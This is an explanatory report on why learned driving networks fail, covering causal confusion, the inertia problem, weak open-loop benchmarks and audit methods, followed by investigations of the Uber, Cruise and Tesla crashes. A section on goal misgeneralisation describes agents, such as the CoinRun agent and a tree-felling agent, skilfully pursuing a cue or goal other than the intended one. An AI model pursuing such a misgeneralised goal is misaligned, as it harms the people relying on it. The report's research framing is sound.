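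If a car waits thirty seconds at a red light, a camera at ten frames a second records 300 frames, and the car pulls away in only one of them. The rule "a stopped car stays stopped" is right 299 times out of 300. A network that learns this rule may stop the car correctly and then never move it again, because the car's lack of speed keeps triggering the rule. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

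A run counted as an inertia failure if the car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with more training data. In most scenarios, training on 10 hours of demonstrations, rather than 50 or 100, gave the best results, because the extra hours mostly added more of the same ordinary driving.

As a remedy, the researchers also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to use visual signs such as a clear road ahead. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still got stuck.

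The researchers also compared two networks that differed only in the random seed used for training. One crashed into other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when there was no danger. Test results for one trained network may therefore not apply to a copy retrained with the same data and design.

### Tests on recordings and tests in control

An open-loop test feeds a network recorded images and measures how far its planned path departs from the human driver's. The network's output has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the network controls the car, so the next image depends on where the car went. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls closed-loop tests more faithful, and notes that safety concerns limit them to simulation.

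Some tests combine simulation with recorded traffic. *DriveE2E* (2025) gives the network simulated images from its own car's position but replays the other vehicles' recorded movements, so they cannot react to that car. This can produce false failures. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes cars in a similar setup that stopped on time, pulled away late and were then hit from behind by a replayed vehicle.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues explain in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) why a network's results on recordings can differ from its results when it controls the car. Suppose the network errs in a share $\epsilon$ of the recorded situations and a drive involves $T$ decisions. If errors had no effect on later situations, the expected number of errors would be $T\epsilon$. But an error can take the car somewhere the expert never went, where another error is more likely, and the worst-case total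 grows as $T^2\epsilon$. With a 1% error rate and 100 decisions, the first formula gives one error and the second gives 100, an error at every decision. Plain imitation often does far better than this worst case, and Spencer and colleagues found that it gave excellent results on common benchmark tasks.

Spencer and colleagues also dispute that the fault is causal. In de Haan's experiments, the network had access to everything that influenced the expert. It would therefore learn the right behaviour by imitation if it had unlimited data covering every situation and was flexible enough to match the expert. On this view, the network relies on the brake light because its data or design is limited, and its errors then carry it into unfamiliar situations. Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden cause would be different. If a driver braked for a siren that no camera recorded, for example, more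 of the same recordings would not help.

The disagreement mainly affects how to repair the network. De Haan's approach is to look for an input to remove, while Spencer's is to use a simulator to find which situations the network gets into, then give those more weight in training.

### How little a recorded score can require

For *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that received only the car's speed, acceleration, heading and a turning command, with no camera input. On nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, its planned path was on average 0.35 metres from the human's. Two leading camera-based planners that also received the car's motion averaged 0.37 and 0.46 metres. The car was driving straight in 73.9% of the data, so continuing as before was usually right.

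They then altered the inputs of VAD, the planner that had an error of 0.37 metres. Blanking the images raised the error only to 0.46 metres, although VAD could no longer detect any object. A false speed reading of zero raised it to 6.16 metres, but this is weaker evidence, since any planner should respond to its speedometer. The images did have some use, because blanking them raised the collision rate of the planned paths from 0.33% to 0.54%. The problem was clearer in how often paths crossed the kerb, which was 2.9% for the network without cameras and 1.6% for UniAD, the other leading planner.

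Newer tests simulate the consequences of a plan, but some still require little reaction to traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) took a recent planner called DrivoR and replaced its current camera view with stored features from earlier drives past the same spot. These features contain the road layout but not the current traffic. They retrained the planner on this input and compared its performance on NAVSIMv1, where the network plans once and a simulator follows the plan for four seconds, with its performance on Bench2Drive, where the network stays in control for a whole route.

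| Input, besides the car's own motion | NAVSIMv1 score | Bench2Drive routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Current camera images | 93.7 | 30.5% |
| Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 | 9.5% |
| Neither | 72.9 | 2.4% |

NAVSIM starts each test with the car's recorded speed and acceleration. If the human had already begun to brake for a red light, a planner can infer this from those values and needs only to remember the junction ahead to continue braking. Bench2Drive starts every car from a standstill. The result shows that a planner can score 91.1 without observing current traffic, which is a weakness of NAVSIM. It does not establish that DrivoR ignores traffic when its cameras work. The researchers also ruled out memorised locations as the main explanation for DrivoR's own scores. On a later version of NAVSIM, its score in Pittsburgh did not fall when they removed that city from its training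 data.

Shortly afterwards, *DriveZero* (2026) reported the first end-to-end network to outscore the human driver on NAVSIMv1. That score is weak evidence of skill in traffic, because a planner can score well on NAVSIMv1 from memory alone. Its leading result on HUGSIM, where the network is in control, is better evidence. However, on a set of mostly straight HUGSIM routes, the memory-based planner scored 32.2, close to the camera-based planner's 36.4.

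### Causal confusion in recent driving networks

Newer designs still show a gap between results on recorded drives and results when the model controls the car. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a model that takes a camera image and written text and outputs a planned path. The text included the car's motion over the previous three seconds. Removing the image raised the error on recorded drives by 7.1% and lowered the safety score by 14.6% when the model controlled the car. In one run with a parked car in the way, the model slowed down when it had the image and kept driving towards the parked car when it did not. These results come from a single model, which collided in 76.6% of the deliberately dangerous scenarios even with normal images.

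*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) also found a large gap in planners that turn random noise into a path step by step, now the most common design. *Lao Siji*, which adapts the driver-assistance program openpilot, compared several ways of training it. Of these, training longer on recordings gave the lowest error on recordings but added the most at-fault failures when the model was driving.

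*GWMDriveVLA* (2026) retrained a driving model without the car's own speed and motion as inputs, and the model's score fell by only 0.6 points from 86.8. This more reassuring result shows that a model can do nearly as well without inputs it might wrongly rely on, at least by that measure. However, the retrained model also performed slightly worse on blurred images.

*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reviews several remedies that developers have tried, including randomly hiding the car's past motion during training and adding reinforcement learning in a simulator. De Haan and colleagues found random hiding less effective than their own interventions. *TerraTransfer* (2026) avoids human demonstrations altogether by training a camera-based policy to match a teacher that learned through self-play. The policy scored 0.490 on HUGSIM, against 0.360 for the best imitation-trained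 rival. However, self-play depends on a reward, so a faulty reward becomes a risk again.

In some cases more data cannot help. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, studied a small module that corrects a robot's existing policy. If the policy proposes action $a_b$ and a human operator overrides it with $a_h$, the module should learn the difference, $a_h - a_b$. They proved that, for any training set, giving the module $a_b$ as an input makes its task equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, because the module can cancel the policy's proposal. They therefore withhold $a_b$. They also observe that each form of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, apart from repeatedly asking an expert, which is expensive.

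### Wrong aim or shortcut?

The CoinRun policy that kept running to the right after the coin had moved also relied on a cue that merely accompanied success. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, trained an agent on 100,000 different levels and then moved the coin. The agent still got the coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 56%, so the trained agent was mostly picking up coins that happened to lie in its way. The 100,000 levels varied in almost everything except the position of the coin, so the agent could not learn from them that position was the wrong cue.

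Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern with visual cues. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The goal in training had been both yellow and a line, so the reward was the same whether the agent followed colour or shape.

The driving cases also count as goal misgeneralisation only if the wrong behaviour involves enough skill. Otherwise they are just shortcut learning, a broader term for relying on a cue that gives the right answer in training for the wrong reason. Shah and colleagues require that the system keeps its abilities in the new setting and performs some non-trivial task there nearly perfectly. Their definition covers imitation as well as reinforcement learning, and it includes new situations that a system brings about itself, as driving networks do. In one of their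 experiments, an agent rewarded for felling trees became good at it and cleared the forest before it learned to let trees grow back.

Target points, which tell many planners where the route goes, may provide the closest driving parallel to the agent that runs skilfully past the coin. *Comfortably Stuck* cites evidence that networks learn to steer towards these points as a shortcut, so a car may steer skilfully to a point when it should do something else. One could make a similar case for the inertia problem, since the stuck car can pull away and drive competently at other times.

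The inertia problem and the brake light are harder to classify as goal misgeneralisation. Staying still takes no skill. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition also requires behaviour that looks more like the pursuit of a reward than like a fixed rule, and "repeat the last action" is a fixed rule. Shortcut learning is the better description of both, while target-point following comes closer to goal misgeneralisation. Shortcut learning is not necessarily less dangerous, because a network that brakes only when its own brake light is on would hit the pedestrian. Both kinds of fault call for training examples in which the right and wrong cues indicate different actions.

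### What an auditor would have to vary

An auditor needs to separate the cues too. For the pedestrian and the brake light, there are four combinations to test.

| | Braking has already begun | Braking has not begun |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian in the road** | Both networks brake | Only the sound network brakes |
| **Road clear** | Only the confused network keeps braking | Neither network brakes |

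Recordings contain many examples of the situations in the top-left and bottom-right cells, where a network that learned the right cue and one that learned the wrong cue behave alike. Examples of the other two are rare because human drivers react quickly. An auditor has to create them, either by starting the test before the driver reacts or by editing the scene and the car's reported motion separately.

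The same method applies to other suspected cues:

- To test reliance on the car's own motion, the auditor can change the speed reading while keeping the images fixed, then blank the images while keeping the speed fixed.
- To test whether steering depends on the image, the auditor can mirror it. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) expects left and right to swap when this happens.
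- To test reactions to traffic, the auditor can insert road users who were not in the recording. When Löwens and colleagues used a benchmark that does this, the memory-based planner scored 28.1 against 53.8 for the camera-based one.
- To test for inertia, the auditor can start the car from a standstill and count runs that time out as well as crashes.

These comparisons need controls. One model in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* gave the same answer only 21% of the time when shown an identical image again, so a different answer to a changed image was weak evidence that it used the image. For another model, the image made no difference among the readable answers. That model had seemed to depend on the image because blank frames often made its output unreadable. A policy that always takes the same action is also a useful baseline, for the same reason as in CoinRun.

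Testing one kind of damage to the image is not enough, because different kinds can move the safety score in opposite directions. He and colleagues found that reducing the image's detail by 90% lowered the score by 31.5%, more than twice as much as removing the image. Shuffling large blocks of the image's internal representation raised the score by 8%, possibly because the model drove more cautiously. Results also depend on the measure used. In Löwens and colleagues' Bench2Drive comparison, the planner with neither cameras nor memories had the highest comfort score but completed only 2.4% of its routes.

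All these experiments used recordings, simulators or games, so they show how a wrong cue can cause a crash but don't link any crash on a public road to a wrong cue. To repeat them on a production car, an auditor needs to run its network with altered inputs, which usually requires the manufacturer's help. The auditor also has to think of the right cue to vary. Moving the coin exposed the fault in CoinRun, but the agent would have played nearly perfectly in a test that changed only the scenery and the obstacles.

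## The Uber and Cruise pedestrian crashes: causes traced through modular software

Investigators had more evidence from two crashes on public roads than recorded drives provide, because the cars ran modular software and logged what each stage computed. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on and dragged her about six metres. In both cases investigators could identify the step that went wrong, but they could not always explain why it did.

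### Tempe: a changing label and a forgotten path

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's software was driving itself along North Mill Avenue at about 45 mph, with one operator in the driver's seat. The pedestrian, aged 49, was crossing the road from the median, far from any crosswalk. The car detected her with radar and with lidar, which measures distances by laser. Its software classified every object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The timings below come from the car's log, as reported in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

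| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Drove on |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | Drove on |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | Drove on |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the next lane | Drove on |
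| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Drove on |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator took the wheel |

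The car slowed slightly after 2.5 seconds because it was going to turn right at the next junction, not because of the pedestrian.

The label mattered because the software predicted an object's path from the usual goal of objects with that label and from the object's earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. A single position gives no direction of travel, so each change erased the evidence that she was walking across the road. The goal associated with the label was also misleading, because the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and treated an "other" object as stationary.

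The correct label would have helped only if the software had kept it, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could predict that one would cross only from the movement it had observed while the label stayed the same.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They defined an emergency as a situation requiring deceleration greater than 7 metres per second squared, or deceleration that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard, without alerting the operator. If a crash was still avoidable after that second, the car braked up to its limits. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because the design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact.

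A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that Uber's limits on braking mattered more than the one-second hold. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when it recognised the emergency. Tempe police determined that it could brake at 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, so full braking with no delay might just have been enough. Under Uber's limits, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum, longer than the time left. Even if the software had started braking at once under those limits, the car would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 35 mph instead of 39.

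The Volvo also had a factory system that could detect pedestrians and brake for them. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. The NTSB's supporting *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the factory system as inactive.

Volvo tested what that system would have done by counterfactual replay, which means rerunning a recorded incident with one thing changed. It simulated twenty variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in seventeen and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which is generous because the difficulty in this crash was recognising the person. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, partly addressed this limitation by testing a standard 2017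 XC90 on a closed course. Travelling at the speed of the crash, the car either avoided a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed down a great deal.

Uber ran its own replay of the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. By then Uber had made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks, and begun to phase out the hold on braking. The replay is good evidence that the newer software would have prevented the crash, but too much of the software had changed to identify which repair was responsible.

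### The operator and the company

Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. Video from inside the car shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log contained no interaction at that time.

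The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It also found that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

Uber had made that job harder. About five months before the crash, it removed the second employee from its test cars, after introducing a tablet that made it easier to record unusual events. Supervisors rarely watched the video from inside the cars, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Perhaps the clearest sign of the problem is that Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and they met such people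 routinely, yet the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing there.

### San Francisco: a front impact recorded as a side impact

Cruise (2024) published the results of two investigations it had commissioned into the crash of 2 October 2023. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators.

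Cruise's robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side when a traffic light turned green. A pedestrian crossing ahead of them against the signal passed through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi began to brake a quarter of a second before it reached her and struck her at 18.6 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

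The robotaxi stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, then started moving again almost immediately. Exponent traced that second movement through the following steps.

1. The software registered a collision. To decide which side of the car had been hit, it looked up where it had last tracked nearby objects.
2. The pedestrian was lying on the road, largely hidden from the lidar. Only her raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
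3. A side impact called for a milder response than a frontal one. The car was to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane. Cruise's digital map had the edge of that lane wrongly labelled, so the software did not accept the position and drove on.
5. The car dragged the pedestrian about six metres, reaching 7.7 mph. One rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software took for a fault in the car, and this triggered an immediate stop.

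The car therefore stopped without ever registering that someone was underneath it. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

Exponent judged the robotaxi's first impact much less harshly than the dragging. To avoid contact, the software would have had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when the pedestrian landed in the lane. Drivers typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, so a human driver would probably have hit her too. But Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have known the car had struck something and would not have driven on without checking.

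There is reason to question Exponent's statement that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. That first collision happened 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi reached her, so by Exponent's own timings the software had about 2.1 seconds in which braking would have prevented contact. A person might have spent all of that time reacting, since people take two to three seconds to respond to unexpected hazards at night, but software can respond faster. The robotaxi had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision. However, its planner checked only whether either of them would cross its own path, not where a collision might throw her. Exponent lists this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor.

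### What Cruise showed regulators

A Cruise engineer worked out from the car's data that it had dragged the pedestrian underneath it, and told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning. More than a hundred employees knew before the company briefed officials later that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging and to answer questions, without pointing the dragging out. Quinn Emanuel reconstructed what each audience received.

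| Audience on 3 October | What Cruise showed | Did Cruise raise the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA | Full video, which kept cutting out; complete file that afternoon | No |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Probably the full video, with connection problems | No |
| City transport agency, police and fire department | Full video, without connection problems | Yes, according to Cruise employees |
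| Journalists | A clip that ended around the moment of the robotaxi's impact | No |

A forensic review could not conclusively establish which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. The department said it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise's staff kept telling journalists that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact, even though senior members of the communications team knew by then that it had moved again.

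A poor connection is harder to use as an excuse for omissions in the written reports. NHTSA requires companies to describe events before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the dragging out of its first two reports and included it only in the third, after GM had urged a fuller review. Notes from the meeting where Cruise's staff prepared to brief NHTSA describe the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly".

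Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and a preoccupation with correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the original collision. Its findings rely mainly on Cruise's documents and employees, because the law firm did not interview the officials who met with Cruise. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the law firm represented GM as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

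On 24 October the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged that the stated reasons included its failure to disclose the dragging. NHTSA had already opened an investigation, and a recall followed. Cruise halted its fleet nationwide, and federal prosecutors began an inquiry, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Bid to Resume Rides* (2024). Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that, as a result, chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff.

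### What the logs could explain

Tracing a fault this way requires both the values the software recorded and the rules that connected them. The Tempe log shows the predicted path returning to "stationary" when the label changed. Uber explained that its software discarded the earlier positions whenever it assigned a new label. Exponent likewise combined frame-by-frame data with Cruise's documents and interviews with Cruise engineers. Crashes involving camera-based end-to-end driving may leave no such sequence of labels to trace.

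Knowing the rules also allowed Exponent to rule out misclassification as the cause of the dragging; the fault was in the pedestrian's recorded position. Cruise's software had repeatedly lost the label "pedestrian" after the Nissan's impact, much as Uber's software had failed to settle on a label in Tempe. But Cruise's collision software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable person, whatever its label, so the car would have responded the same way if the label had been correct throughout.

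The logs contain much less information about why the software produced a wrong label. The NTSB gives two accounts in the same report. In one passage, the software never labelled the woman in Tempe a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for that. In another, the software could identify pedestrians anywhere but did not assign them the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB attributes the wrong label to the general difficulty of identifying objects. The second account fits the described design better, because the software assigned goals during path prediction, which came after labelling. Neither account identifies what in the radar and lidar data led the software to label her a vehicle.

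The bicycle at her side is an obvious possible cause of the wrong labels, and a shortage of similar examples in the training data is another. Investigators could have tested the bicycle's effect by replaying the sensor data with the bicycle removed, and tested whether a crosswalk would have mattered by adding one to the map. The NTSB describes no such tests. It could make its recommendations without them because it held that Uber should have expected wrong labels and built in protection against them.

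Outsiders cannot check some of the technical steps in the San Francisco case. Cruise published Exponent's analysis but blacked out passages, including much of the description of how the car detects collisions, to protect business information. Exponent also depended on Cruise for its data and says it cannot guarantee that the material was complete.

### A line of logic, a design decision or an organisation

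The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and lack of measures against inattention as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there, probably while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB did not mention the software in its statement of cause. Elsewhere in the report, it treated the discarded positions and the restricted braking as risks that Uber should have managed.

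The evidence supports the claim that an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash, and a similar claim about the factory brakes. The replay of Uber's later software suggests that better software would also have been enough. Asking whether each change would have prevented the crash therefore identifies several causes but doesn't rank them. Putting the operator first is a judgement, and it fits poorly with the NTSB's own finding that people do this kind of monitoring badly. The NTSB's six recommendations focus instead on organisations, and were addressed to Uber, NHTSA, the state of Arizona, and the association of state motor vehicle administrators. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote separately that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

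Exponent gives a much narrower explanation for San Francisco: the root cause of the dragging was that the car mistook the collision for a side impact, and the tracking error and mislabelled map contributed. This mistake led to the dragging because Cruise had designed its cars to move off after hitting a person if the impact seemed to come from the side. A rule that kept the car still whenever it might have hit a person would have prevented the dragging despite the tracking error and the faulty map. It would also have left more cars stopped in traffic, the risk that the pull-over manoeuvre was meant to reduce.

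The organisational causes of that decision remain largely unexamined. Exponent's remit excluded Cruise's safety culture and wider safety systems, and Quinn Emanuel's covered the company's dealings with regulators but not its safety processes. Quinn Emanuel does describe a meeting the day after the crash at which engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Neither firm set out to establish how Cruise had tested its cars' response to side impacts before the crash, or how the wrong lane edge had got into its map.

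## Three Tesla investigations: what vehicle data settled and what it left open

Investigators of the Uber and Cruise crashes could read what each stage of the software had computed. Tesla's cars also record a lot of data, but the fullest records go to the company. Outsiders have to request them, seek them in court or recover them from a damaged computer.

The cars in these cases ran two products. Autopilot, the older one, keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets and through junctions. Both are "Level 2" systems, which means the driver must watch the road and remains responsible for the driving.

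### Katy: a pedal reading

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street with a 30 mph speed limit in Katy, Texas. The street ends at a junction where drivers have to turn right. The car went straight on and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a person inside. The driver, who was alone in the car, had minor injuries. It was still daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

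The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report from July, states that the driver had engaged FSD and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. Investigators can therefore attribute the speed to the pedal. Without the accelerator reading, they would have had an obvious reason to suspect that the network had failed to recognise the end of the road.

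Investigators cannot yet say why the driver pressed the accelerator. A driver who mistook it for the brake, fell ill or meant to speed up could leave the same reading. The preliminary report doesn't give the time the pedal went down, so it is unclear whether the car had already done something that alarmed the driver. The report also doesn't state whether FSD was still steering, what its planned direction was at the junction, or whether it gave a warning. There is also a design question of whether a car with FSD engaged should accept full acceleration towards the end of a residential street.

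The NTSB says its findings may change and that it is still investigating all aspects of the crash. NHTSA has opened its own investigation.

### Key Largo: obstacles detected, no alert

An accelerator override also complicates the older case. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

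Her family and Angulo sued Tesla. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the pretrial evidence. The car had detected a stop sign, the line at the junction, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. It gave McGee no audible alert about any of them and did not apply its emergency brakes.

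Much of the evidence on timing comes from a "collision snapshot", a file the car assembled after the crash. According to Electrek (2025), it held video from the sensors, messages between the car's components and data from the crash recorder. Engineers can use such a file to make an augmented video, which overlays what the software had detected and where it planned to go. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) describes the video the jury saw, in which the software detects a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet while planning a path straight through the Tahoe.

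These distances matter more once they are converted into time. The table assumes a steady 62 mph, or about 28 metres per second.

| Event | Distance from the crash | Time left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver could see the junction | At least 305 m | 11 s | McGee's testimony |
| Radar picked up the parked Tahoe | More than 107 m | 3.8 s | Claim by the plaintiffs |
| Software detected a vehicle | 52 m | 1.9 s | Augmented video |
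| Software detected a pedestrian | 35 m | 1.3 s | Augmented video |

On a dry road, a car braking hard from 62 mph needs roughly 48 metres to stop, so immediate automatic braking at 52 metres might just have avoided the Tahoe. An alert at that distance would have come too late. Even a driver who reacted in 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, the range Exponent gave for expected hazards in its report on the Cruise crash, would have hit the Tahoe at about 46 to 57 mph, and McGee was looking at the floor. An alert at 107 metres could have given a driver with those reaction times room to stop. The claim that a warning would have prevented the crash depends largely on whether the software should have acted on the radar signal earlier, when it had detected an echo from a stationary object but had not yet recognised an obstacle.

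The snapshot did not settle why the car failed to brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off automatic emergency braking. The plaintiffs' engineering expert, Alan Moore, acknowledged that he had never conclusively said the system should have activated.

### How the snapshot disappeared and came back

For more than a year, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the snapshot. Most of the snapshot's history can be reconstructed from court records and Thadani and Siddiqui's account.

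1. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car's Autopilot computer packed the data into one file and sent it to Tesla. A server confirmed receipt.
2. The car then "unlinked" its own copy. This marks a file for deletion but can leave its contents in place until the computer writes something else over them.
3. About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician gave him data from the media unit and told him that it was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it.
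4. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward cameras and diagnostic logs, but no snapshot under either of the two identifiers it searched. It concluded that the car had never sent one.
5. In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Highway Patrol. They hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking such computers apart. He opened a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's storage and found the data within minutes, along with the confirmation that Tesla had received it.

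Greentheonly had opposed Tesla's proposal to switch on the original computer and see what it held, because starting it could have triggered a software update that overwrote the deleted file. He worked from a copy instead.

Tesla called its failure to find the file a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. Its lawyer Joel Smith described the company's handling as "clumsy" and argued that Tesla had no reason to hide the data, since the video helped its case by showing how much time an attentive driver would have had. The disappearance of the copy on Tesla's servers is harder to explain. A Tesla software manager testified that somebody had probably deleted or moved it by accident, Law360 reported, but he did not know how or why.

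The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberate concealment and asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case in their favour as a penalty. She refused in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). She found a "negligent failure" to locate and produce the evidence but not enough proof of intent, and she noted that the plaintiffs now had the data three months before trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs for recovering the data and for the related legal work.

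Some later accounts are harsher on Tesla than her ruling was. In October 2025, a different judge, Michael Robinson, made a finding of "willful" violations in another lawsuit against Tesla, according to an Electrek report from that time. Electrek's later article *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* wrongly attributes that finding to the trial judge in this case.

### What the jury decided

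In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The company owed about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

A commentary from Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, identifies two main theories of defective design in the lawsuit: that drivers could turn Autopilot on where the manual said not to use it, including on roads like this one, and that it did too little to keep them attentive. In the three months he owned the car, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because he had ignored its warnings. He could restore it just by shifting into park and back into drive. On the final journey he had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

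One expert for the plaintiffs believed that a longer lockout after a strikeout would have prevented the crash. That is plausible, but it rests on a guess about what McGee would have done without Autopilot. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that turning Autopilot off would not have stopped him from accelerating, and that he could have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot. Both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

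Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which also supports Tesla, argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that cars that brake for objects outside their lane would also brake for hazards that aren't there and risk being hit from behind. The appeal was pending when the Chamber filed its brief (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

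The appeal may change who pays, but it is unlikely to establish why the software planned a path through a parked car. A jury can hold a company liable for letting people use a product on unsuitable roads without deciding that question.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

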